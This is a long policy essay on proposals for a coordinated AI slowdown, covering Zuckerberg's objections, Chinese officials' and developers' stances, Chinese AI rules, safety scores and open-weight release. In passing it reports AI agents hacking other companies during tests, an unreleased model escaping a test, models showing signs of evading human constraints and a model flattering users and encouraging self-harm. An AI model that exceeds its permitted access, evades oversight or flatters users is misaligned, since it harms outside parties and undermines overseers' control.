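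The worse difficulty is that the victim may not be a customer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when nobody was using them as a product. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that one of Meta's own models had also hacked another company, days before the essay appeared. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a pause, told Chan and Ortutay that AI models had done this at least three times. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Deliberate misuse is a further problem, because an agent that does exactly what its user asks would also do what a thief asks.

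Zuckerberg accepts that agents need legal and safety limits, and he wants society to ensure that defenders always have more computing power than attackers. He proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, along with engineers to help it repair critical systems before release. This proposal is good and would give the government earlier warning than a test of the finished model. However, by making it, he concedes that customers' choices are not enough by themselves, and the government might not consider a company like Hugging Face critical.

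### Liability for harm

Zuckerberg said AI companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Liability can protect bystanders in a way that customers' preferences cannot, because a company may have to compensate people who never bought anything from it.

The weakness is that a company cannot pay more than it has. If a disaster would cost D and the company can pay at most W, a safety measure that lowers the chance of disaster by Δp saves the public Δp × D on average. It saves the company only

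Δp × min(D, W)

Suppose a company can pay at most $1 trillion in damages and a disaster would cost $20 trillion. A safety measure costing $20 billion a year would cut the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. On average, the measure would save the public $100 billion a year but save the company only $5 billion, which is less than the measure costs. Liability alone therefore gives the company no reason to adopt it, and if the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue.

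Liability is also slow. Meta's $18 billion settlement shows that courts can make a technology company pay, but it came many years after children began using the platforms and equals only about an eighth of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026.

Zuckerberg's best reply concerns biological weapons, the usual example of a harm too large to compensate. He wrote that people have been able to make dangerous compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would control the physical materials, speed up the development of cures, and change course if harmful examples began to emerge. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he also accepted in the July op-ed that governments and other institutions should coordinate on deploying AI responsibly where there are biological risks.

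Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, by a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle an irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic. This is the most damaging objection to his case. Controlling materials could prevent an attack, but if people wait for examples of harm before acting, the first example could be the pandemic itself. The good record of past decades is only mildly reassuring, because few people had the skill to carry out such an attack, and AI may supply it.

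### Delaying alone

ABC News reported that Zuckerberg says Meta held back Muse, its personal assistant, for several months to make it safe, without first asking its rivals to do the same. He told NBC that each laboratory should take whatever time it needs internally and that industry-wide coordination was unnecessary.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has a similar view. He said at the Dreamforce conference on 15 September that a company with an unsafe product should pause and fix it, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in the race, so Huang is not a neutral judge.

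The delay to Muse and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence that a company will sometimes wait without an agreement. But in both cases the company held back a product because of concerns about that product. Slowing the training of future models is harder, because a laboratory must let rivals gain on it before anyone has found a fault. In August Zuckerberg himself called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", and wrote that once AI can improve itself, a laboratory that does not devote substantial compute to self-improvement will fall behind. If he is right, a careful laboratory that slows down alone will fall behind careless rivals, which is the problem coordination is supposed to solve.

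He could reply that a joint slowdown would hold up laboratories that had no problem while foreign ones carried on. He wrote that any policy that delayed American releases by even a month could endanger American leadership. Amodei, who also spoke at Dreamforce, said that companies were using perhaps 5 or 10% of the possible value of existing AI. Customers could therefore still gain plenty from today's models during a slowdown, but this does not address the worry about China.

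Zuckerberg and Amodei are closer on China than their public quarrel suggests. Zuckerberg also wrote that taking extra time over new risks might be safer if American laboratories extended their lead by more than a few months. Amodei limits a slowdown to the length of the lead. They disagree mainly about whether the present lead is long enough to allow a slowdown, and a lead of about three months over Moonshot is close to the point where Zuckerberg's answer would change.

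Zuckerberg accepts coordination in one other case. He thinks laboratories should watch any AI that is improving itself and "coordinate and adjust appropriately" at any sign of harmful behaviour. He could argue that the summer's break-ins do not meet this condition because they happened in cybersecurity tests, but a later incident easily could. Laboratories that had never agreed how to slow down together would then have to work it out during an emergency, which is why the July signatories wanted the tools ready beforehand.

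### Balancing power with power

In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg says he is "personally more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others discuss. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when he was in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He reasons the same way about cybersecurity, where one person with superintelligent help could break into almost anything, but universal access would help people repair every system.

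This works where one person's power cancels another's, as it does with lawyers. It partly works in cybersecurity, because fixing a flaw stops every attacker from using it, but an attacker needs only one system that nobody has fixed. It does not work in biology, because being able to make a virus does not protect anyone from somebody else's virus.

A second objection is that people can use a powerful AI without controlling it. *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* (Serious Insights) says that "Access is not power", because a person whose agent comes from Meta still depends on Meta. *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) points out that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's compute.

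Zuckerberg promises several protections, including a private mode that even Meta cannot read, free versions of its AI, and an auction to keep the price of extra compute low. He has also given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check each model against them. That is better than one man deciding alone, but Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

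Another safeguard he proposes may be too weak, judging by his own figures. He fears that a single self-improving system could learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. Such a system would need only 1% of the world's compute to have more intelligence than all others combined. To prevent this, he wants companies to devote a large majority of their compute to serving people. But the five largest owners each have, on average, about 13% of the world's compute. An owner with that share could use nine-tenths of it to serve customers and still have 1.3% of the world's compute for self-improvement, which is more than the 1% such a system would need.

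His argument therefore depends on several laboratories reaching this stage at about the same time, a possibility he discusses. He also wants Meta to spend enough on self-improvement to remain competitive, so the amount depends on what its rivals spend. This part of his argument supports an agreement, because a common limit would let Meta spend less without falling behind, and he says that serving people instead of racing towards self-improvement is one of the best ways to develop AI safely.

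His argument about secrecy is stronger. He wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. A slowdown that delayed releases but not training would have that effect. Embedded evaluators might know what the models could do, but the public would have no comparable models to defend itself with. This is a good reason for a slowdown to limit training as well as releases.

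### Meta's record and its dissenters

Meta has made safety promises before, including some it made with other leading developers in Seoul in 2024. In February 2025 it published its Frontier AI Framework, in which it said it would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out a catastrophic attack. It would stop developing a model that uniquely made such an attack possible if it could not reduce the danger. The 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not the risk of an AI escaping human control.

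That July, Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Musk's company signed the safety chapter. Meta did sign the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which Yank-Jacobs says Zuckerberg wrote. The company has been more willing to make commitments it can interpret and enforce itself than to accept standards outsiders draw up.

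Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was Meta's best-known scientist and for years considered fears of extinction baseless. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argued that language models lacked abilities that even a cat has, such as understanding the physical world, and that people would design more capable systems to be controllable. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company.

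Zuckerberg expects superintelligence soon and thinks it could become dangerous if one party controlled it, so he cannot rely on LeCun's technical argument. He also lacks the full support of his senior scientists. His chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and his director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, signed the July staff statement.

The signatories asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible, so someone could sign and still agree with Zuckerberg that nobody should use them yet. But it would be hard to sign while believing, as he wrote in August, that a policy delaying American releases by a month could do serious damage. The people responsible for Meta's research and safety evidently take the case for a slowdown more seriously than he does, but he still makes the decision.

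### The end of Meta's open-weights habit

Meta's reputation for giving away its best models is out of date. It released the weights of its Llama models from 2023 onwards, and in 2024 Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", as Fortune (2025) recalled. He began to retreat in July 2025. His essay *Personal Superintelligence*, published by Meta, repeated the aim of giving everyone powerful AI but warned that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

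By then Meta had already hired a new research team. Meta came to prioritize proprietary models it could charge for, while Llama appeared to be heading for retirement, according to Jewish World Review. Zuckerberg partly reversed this in August 2026. Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, and promised to release the weights of a version of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. But he committed only to releasing "some" open-source models, and Meta's strongest line, Muse Wonder, is closed. By December, Amazon had the best American model that anyone could download.

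Keeping a model closed makes Meta easier to bring into a slowdown, because Meta can still restrict, correct or withdraw the model, whereas it could not recall Llama. Closed access also weakens Zuckerberg's argument about power, because Muse Wonder's users have access on Meta's terms, much as Claude's users have access on Anthropic's.

### Who gains from speed

Many critics think Zuckerberg's philosophy is simply Meta's business plan. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, reads the September post as an attempt to stop anyone from interfering while Meta catches up. Platformer notes how well Zuckerberg's policies would suit the company. Building data centres faster would help Meta expand, export controls would hold back its Chinese rivals, and looser rules on training data might help it against copyright lawsuits. Legal protection for distillation would let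 it learn from stronger models.

Meta also has a lot of money at stake. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an interview published the day the model came out, Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 he was about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the new team's models. Someone who has just committed that much will not want to agree to a slowdown while his company is behind.

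But the same suspicion applies to the people calling for a slowdown, as Anthropic's critics pointed out in September. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that in July Amodei wanted tighter controls on distillation, a technique that mainly helps companies that are behind. Each man favours the rule on distillation that suits his company's position. Altman, who sells closed models, supports investment in open ones while telling the White House that government should build the means to slow AI down.

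Their earlier statements suggest that none of them invented his views for this dispute. Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, before OpenAI had a product. Zuckerberg accused Musk of spreading "doomsday scenarios" in 2017 (Lui, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*, 2017). Zuckerberg's optimism about AI therefore predates Meta's need to catch up, though his enthusiasm for open weights has varied with the company's interests.

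If his opposition comes mostly from Meta's need to catch up, it should weaken now that Meta is close to the front, because a rule that keeps every company in place would hurt Meta less. Muse Wonder came out only in October, so it is too early to tell.

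## Why Chinese developers decline to slow, and what restraint they practise

Zuckerberg answered the laboratory heads himself, but the first response from China came from the government. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI.

*GT Economic Investigates* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that Guo was replying to a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security. He objected to the portrayal of China as a danger and called for AI to develop openly, for everyone's benefit. In the Carnegie discussion by Leicht and Singer, Singer took this as Beijing rejecting a slowdown, but Guo's words were narrower. The newspaper does not quote him as saying that AI is safe, or that China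 would never agree to slow down.

State media went much further. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the Global Times that the leaders were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that audits and safety tests cost newcomers more than they cost established companies. The newspaper also pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion by selling shares, and that Anthropic was buying large amounts of compute, including $45 billion worth from one supplier.

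These are mostly the objections that Sacks and Karpf made in America, with China added. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who see no real difference between Amodei and the American politicians who reject a slowdown, because they think both want to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that none of the companies would hold back, because each wanted only its rivals to do so.

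Ma was partly wrong, because by the end of November both Anthropic and OpenAI said they had slowed some internal work. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining from November to January to secure its model weights, clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. But Lifland estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days, so it only slightly weakens Ma's claim.

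The charge of containment is harder to dismiss, because Amodei's essay asks for it. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic also competes with Chinese open models. 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese news site, accurately describes Amodei as afraid both that AI will run out of control and that China will overtake America. He believes the chip controls make a slowdown possible, but a Chinese company sees a rival asking it to slow down while also asking Washington to slow it further by withholding chips.

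### Catching up before worrying

Xu Zhijun (Eric Xu) is the rotating chairman of Huawei, which makes most of China's domestic AI chips. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see* (2026) reports his remarks at the company's annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September. He said American developers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and that they may therefore see risks Chinese developers cannot. He concluded that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel those risks too.

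Huawei later published its own record of the session. According to IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), Xu said Chinese developers might then come to feel the way the leading Americans do. He also wanted to balance developing AI with managing its risks. Unlike the experts in the Global Times, he accepted that the Americans might have a real reason to be afraid, and he described what could change Chinese developers' minds.

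Huawei, like Nvidia, has an interest in speed. But Xu also said that it could not make enough AI equipment to meet Chinese demand, so it would lose few sales in a modest slowdown. Zilan Qian, an outside researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, shares his premise. Qian said that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*).

Xu's argument is hard to reconcile with state media coverage that week. Qi's article cites a Stanford report in which the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by only 2.7%. If Chinese laboratories are that close, they should be able to see nearly everything that worries the Americans. Xu can reply that the Americans have not released the frightening systems, and he is probably right, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased research system.

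Official attitudes had not softened much by December. At a forum in Hong Kong on the 2nd, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not hinder it over "one concern or another". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He proposed treating AI like civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and requiring companies to report incidents.

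Gao would, however, restrict systems that can go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Those restrictions might well cover a system that designs its own successor, and full recursive self-improvement is what Amodei most wants to limit. The two men could therefore support similar rules for the most dangerous kind of AI while disagreeing about slowing AI in general.

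Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the session, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set for it. If so, a rule that restricts models after they exceed those limits would come too late, and developers would have to slow down some distance before reaching them.

### What the heads of the laboratories have said

The Chinese companies nearest the frontier are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and MiniMax, though Huawei also trains models. None of the five companies' heads is known to have answered the September call. Several of them have talked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but they have said much less about its dangers.

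The fullest account of the views of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is an unofficial transcript that he has not confirmed. It appears to record his four-hour meeting with investors, and it spread online after DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in May 2026, 40% of it from Liang. In the answers translated in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang said that the company builds models mainly to help it build the next ones faster. He expected AGI to arrive without any one critical point, but thought progress could become non-linear as AI sped up AI research. He saw no ceiling to what larger language models could do.

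If the transcript is genuine, DeepSeek's plan is an early form of the process that Amodei wants the law to limit. In the published exchanges, nobody asked Liang whether the plan might be dangerous, and he did not bring it up. Investors rarely ask about this, so his silence is weak evidence of what he believes.

Liang has less choice about his pace than Amodei. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that Liang called computing power DeepSeek's biggest constraint. A company that cannot get the chips it wants is already moving more slowly than it would like, and is unlikely to volunteer to slow down further.

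Others at DeepSeek have been more open. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, the senior researcher Chen Deli said he was extremely positive about the technology but viewed its impact on society negatively. *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity* reports his forecast that AI could threaten jobs within five to ten years and might take over the rest of human work within ten to twenty. By then, he said, technology companies would need to act as society's "defender". Chen was worried about unemployment, which is a different danger from AI escaping human control.

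Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and only a starting point. He described the company's final aim, self-improving superintelligence, as an opportunity. Yan Junjie of MiniMax told the Shanghai AI conference that year that no single organisation would monopolise AI, which is close to Zuckerberg's view. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot did discuss the danger. In a January 2026 talk, he recounted asking his company's model, Kimi, whether people should keep developing AI that might threaten them. The reply was that giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and Yang evidently agreed. Zhipu's clearest statement about catastrophic risk is still its signature on the Seoul commitments.

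These people's silence since September is weak evidence of what they privately think. The Foreign Ministry replied within two days, so a founder who then agreed with Amodei would have publicly contradicted the government. Even Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes freely, broke off a passage about communism in a blog post that month because he feared it would not get past the censors.

### The reasons, and what could remove them

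Liu's post went viral in China, and *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates much of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, and expects AI to match him at it within six months or a year. He keeps working for a reason that an employee in San Francisco could also give: if he stopped, other companies would end his career in the same way, so he feels that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

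His other reason is to keep Anthropic from controlling the most advanced AI, which he wrote would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to take it down, and readers overwhelmingly supported him. The comparison is grotesque, but Amodei reasoned similarly when he compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Each man wants his own side to keep going because he fears what the other would do with a lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, such enmity makes every team less careful.

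Zhang thinks Chinese observers misread Amodei. Analysts in Beijing study American balance sheets and polls and look for a coordinated plot against China, so they overlook how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs and how bitterly they quarrel. When Zhang explained Amodei's outlook to a Chinese acquaintance at a machine-learning conference, the acquaintance could hardly believe it was so simple. Chinese engineers had long assumed they shared the hopes and commercial pragmatism of their American counterparts, and Zhang says they were furious to learn otherwise.

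This distrust is probably the hardest of the Chinese reasons to remove. If Chinese developers decline to slow only because they are behind, catching up would remove that reason, though once ahead they might not want to give up the lead. Evidence could change the minds of those who see little danger. Jensen Huang exaggerated when he said in September that nobody in China talks about AI doom, but Chen's remarks do suggest that jobs are a more natural worry there than extinction. Distrust also weakens the evidence, because a Chinese engineer who thinks Anthropic's warnings are a sales pitch will learn nothing from them.

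The Chinese government gives developers a reason not to slow down and also limits their freedom to do so. DeepSeek does not depend on it for money, if the investor transcript is right in quoting Liang as saying that the government "won't give me a single cent". But no Chinese company could join an agreement with American rivals against Beijing's wishes. The government has also made AI a matter of national policy at the highest level. In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the Shanghai AI conference in person for the first time and gave his most extensive statement on AI so far, according to Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026). The government's power over developers could also help bring about a slowdown, because it could impose one on every Chinese laboratory, including those whose founders disagreed.

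### What Chinese law requires

Chinese developers already accept controls that no American developer faces. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on what their services produce, including a duty to uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must assess its security and register it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

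A technical standard from February 2024 shows what such an assessment involved. It lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, stolen trade secrets and breaches of privacy. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and needs acceptable answers to 90%. It also keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Another set contains questions the model should answer on subjects such as Chinese politics and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. This limit stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

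These pass rates make sense for embarrassing answers, which do limited harm one at a time. They would be much too loose for help with a biological weapon. Suppose that each new wording of a dangerous question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one answer would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

and a determined attacker would make more than 20 attempts.

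The rules also apply too late to address many of the dangers that worry Amodei, because they cover public services and exempt companies' internal research. If an unreleased Chinese model escaped from an internal test and hacked another company, as an OpenAI model did, its developer might have broken hacking laws but not these registration rules. The rules do not limit the use of an unreleased model to build the next one either, which DeepSeek reportedly wants to do.

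The 2024 standard already advised companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for its possible use in making malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for these risks. Reuters reported in September that China was drafting a compulsory national standard for the safety of AI agents, and that its wider safeguards were meant to cover agents that bypass controls or attack outside systems.

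### Promises and frameworks

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that first signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. MiniMax and another Chinese start-up, 01.AI, joined later.

In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses by attacking them, protect data and be more open about their safety work. Much of this resembles the Seoul text. The main omission is Seoul's promise to hold back a model whose risks the developer cannot contain, so a signatory could release such a model without breaking any of its commitments.

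Safety promises may not mean much. Colville says in *China's Global AI Firewall* that many frontier companies have abandoned the safety commitments they made at international summits, so a Chinese company that never signed one is not necessarily less careful than a Western company that did.

The most detailed Chinese plan for catastrophic risks came from outside these companies. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published a framework with two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, after which a developer needs stronger safeguards. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and a developer whose model crosses it should stop deploying or developing the model until the risk comes down. The framework resembles the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, but no developer has to follow it,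 and DeepSeek, Moonshot and the others did not write it.

The same organisations also applied it. Their technical report tested more than 20 models, both Chinese and American, in seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- AI research without human control
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none did for cyberattacks or uncontrolled research, and the researchers could not rule out that models had crossed it for biological and chemical weapons. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 422*, quotes their finding that all the frontier models "significantly exceed human expert performance" on tests that stand in for knowledge of biological hazards. Most models also complied with openly harmful requests about chemicals.

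Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, read the report as evidence that China cares about the same risks as his company. Some Chinese researchers clearly do, which contradicts Huang's claim that nobody in China discusses catastrophe. The report's results are dated, since the best models of July 2025 were far weaker than today's. Answering questions about hazardous biology is also much easier than making a weapon.

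### How the companies themselves score

DeepSeek has published some safety tests of its own. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, it rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's, and reported that the model was considerably safer with DeepSeek's separate filtering system, which is not included with the downloadable weights.

Outside testing produced less favourable results. In September 2025 CAISI, a US government institute, used a common jailbreaking technique on several DeepSeek models. The most secure one complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but bias alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

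The Future of Life Institute grades whole companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators from published documents and a company questionnaire. The indicators cover risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for existential safety, governance and information sharing. Eight independent experts then graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

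| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Zhipu | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 |
| Alibaba | Not graded | 0.98 |

The Chinese companies scored badly, but so did two American ones. In December Zhipu scored slightly higher than Meta and almost as high as Musk's company, which belongs to the founder network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored far higher than everyone else on this list, and nationality does not explain the gap.

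Zhipu and DeepSeek both rose from an F to a D in five months. Some of that may be real improvement, but the indicators changed between editions. Companies also score higher for publishing what they do, so a careful laboratory that didn't publish its practices would get a poor grade. Neither edition graded Moonshot, and the scores predate all the Chinese models that came close to the frontier in 2026.

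Chinese developers are required to do more to control what their models say than to find out what their models can do. They have to pass a 1,000-question test before a public launch, and risk losing their permission to operate if they fail. Testing for dangerous abilities is mostly voluntary, and research institutes have done the best of it. The two kinds of work overlap, because a company that has learned to make its model reliably refuse political questions has the staff and methods to make it refuse questions about nerve gas. But training a model to refuse questions would not reveal whether it was deceiving its developers.

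### Warnings from inside the system

The strongest sign of change came in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

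Officials read *Qiushi* to learn which views the leadership considers acceptable, though its articles are not law. A Chinese founder who worries publicly about losing control of AI can now cite this essay in the Party's own journal. That removes some of the political risk that may have kept founders quiet in September.

China has no comprehensive AI law, but Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one, Kanchwala reports. On 3 November the economic planning agency repeated the promise and said it would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). If "whole life cycle" includes training and internal use, such standards could close the largest gap in the present rules, but the phrase is vague enough that the standards could leave both out.

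Foreign visitors have also noticed the interest in safety. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Nathan Goes to China* spent two weeks in China in July 2026, attended the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing, and came back arguing against the common assumption that China will never slow down. He does not name the people he met, so nobody can check how representative they were. A few weeks after the *Qiushi* essay, Gao still told an audience in Hong Kong that development comes first. Chinese officials seem to be moving more towards stricter control of particular dangers than towards a slower pace.

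### Whether concern grows with capability

Singer thinks Beijing's refusal reflects current relations with America more than a permanent position, and that it may change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Xu made nearly the same prediction but concluded from it that Chinese developers should hurry towards the point where they would become worried, whereas Singer only describes what may happen when they get there.

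Amodei founded a company over concerns about safety, yet he came to support a slowdown only after the events of summer 2026. If he needed experience to persuade him, Liang or Yang may need at least as much.

But people can worry about advanced AI before they can build it. Altman was warning about superintelligence in 2015. No Chinese laboratory had anything resembling a modern language model that year, yet Huang Tiejun, later a leading figure at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that nothing fundamental prevented a machine from matching or surpassing the human brain. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes his long interest in the safety of such systems.

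Nor is building capable AI enough to convince a company's leader of the risks. Meta has nearly reached the frontier, and Zuckerberg hasn't changed his mind. His senior scientists do seem more worried than he is, so the experience may persuade researchers before it persuades their employers.

Moonshot offers a rough test of Xu's prediction. By one broad measure, the model it unveiled in October matched the one Anthropic had released in early September, which was newer than any public model available when American staff signed their statement in July. If reaching a certain score were enough to cause alarm, Moonshot's researchers should have been alarmed by the autumn, but its founder has said nothing publicly to suggest that they were. The scores may overstate the model's ability, the frightening behaviour may appear only in larger unreleased systems, or people at Moonshot may be worried and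 keeping it to themselves. Moonshot may also not have tested whether its models deceive it or evade its controls, and a laboratory that skips such tests can build a dangerous model without noticing any risk.

Another weakness of Xu's advice to speed up is that Chinese developers can learn that such models are dangerous without building one themselves. Reuters reported that OpenAI had promised in September to regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. If Chinese engineers believed OpenAI's disclosures, they could learn from them at once, while still three months behind. Xu's plan makes most sense for developers who believe only what they have seen for themselves, as many in China may after the quarrels of 2026.

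A three-month delay before Chinese developers become worried would matter little if early failures are as mild as the Hugging Face break-in, but a great deal if the first convincing evidence is a catastrophe. Xu's view would have stronger support if a Chinese laboratory withheld a finished model because of how it behaved, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but none has yet announced doing so.

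## What released model weights do to other developers' restraint

In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but planned to hold back the weights for two weeks, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards first. In the meantime, only chosen security partners could use it, under controlled conditions. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying weights.

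The protection was bound to be temporary. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

### Why publication cannot be undone

A company that sells access to a model runs it on computers the company controls, so it can block a request, close an account, repair a fault or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading over three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

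Once the weights are public, anyone who has a copy can pass it on. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) puts total downloads of Chinese open-weight language models above 10 billion, though one user may account for many of them. People run the copies on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they ask, and they can leave out any filter outside the model. Refusals trained into the model are harder to remove, but further training can do it. That takes some skill, but only one person needs it, because that person can publish the altered copy.

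The largest models are hard to run because of their size. Kimi K3, for example, takes up 1.5 terabytes. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the main concern is misuse of such models by well-resourced groups. However, people with ordinary computers can still rent an open model from a hosting company. Some developers also attach licence conditions to their models. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that companies selling access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot if they earn more than $20 million a year. Criminals have no reason to obey such a licence, although cloud companies will.

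Tse and colleagues, who wrote the framework, work at Concordia AI and at Z.ai, a leading publisher of open weights. They leave out loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This seems a little generous to open release, since they also warn that flaws in an open model spread to everything people build on it and that nobody can make those people install a fix.

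### Holding back a model and holding back its weights

Restraint in building means not training a more capable model, or training it more slowly. Restraint in release means keeping a finished model private, limiting who may use it, or adding safeguards. Anthropic showed restraint in building when it delayed pretraining, and OpenAI showed restraint in release when it decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

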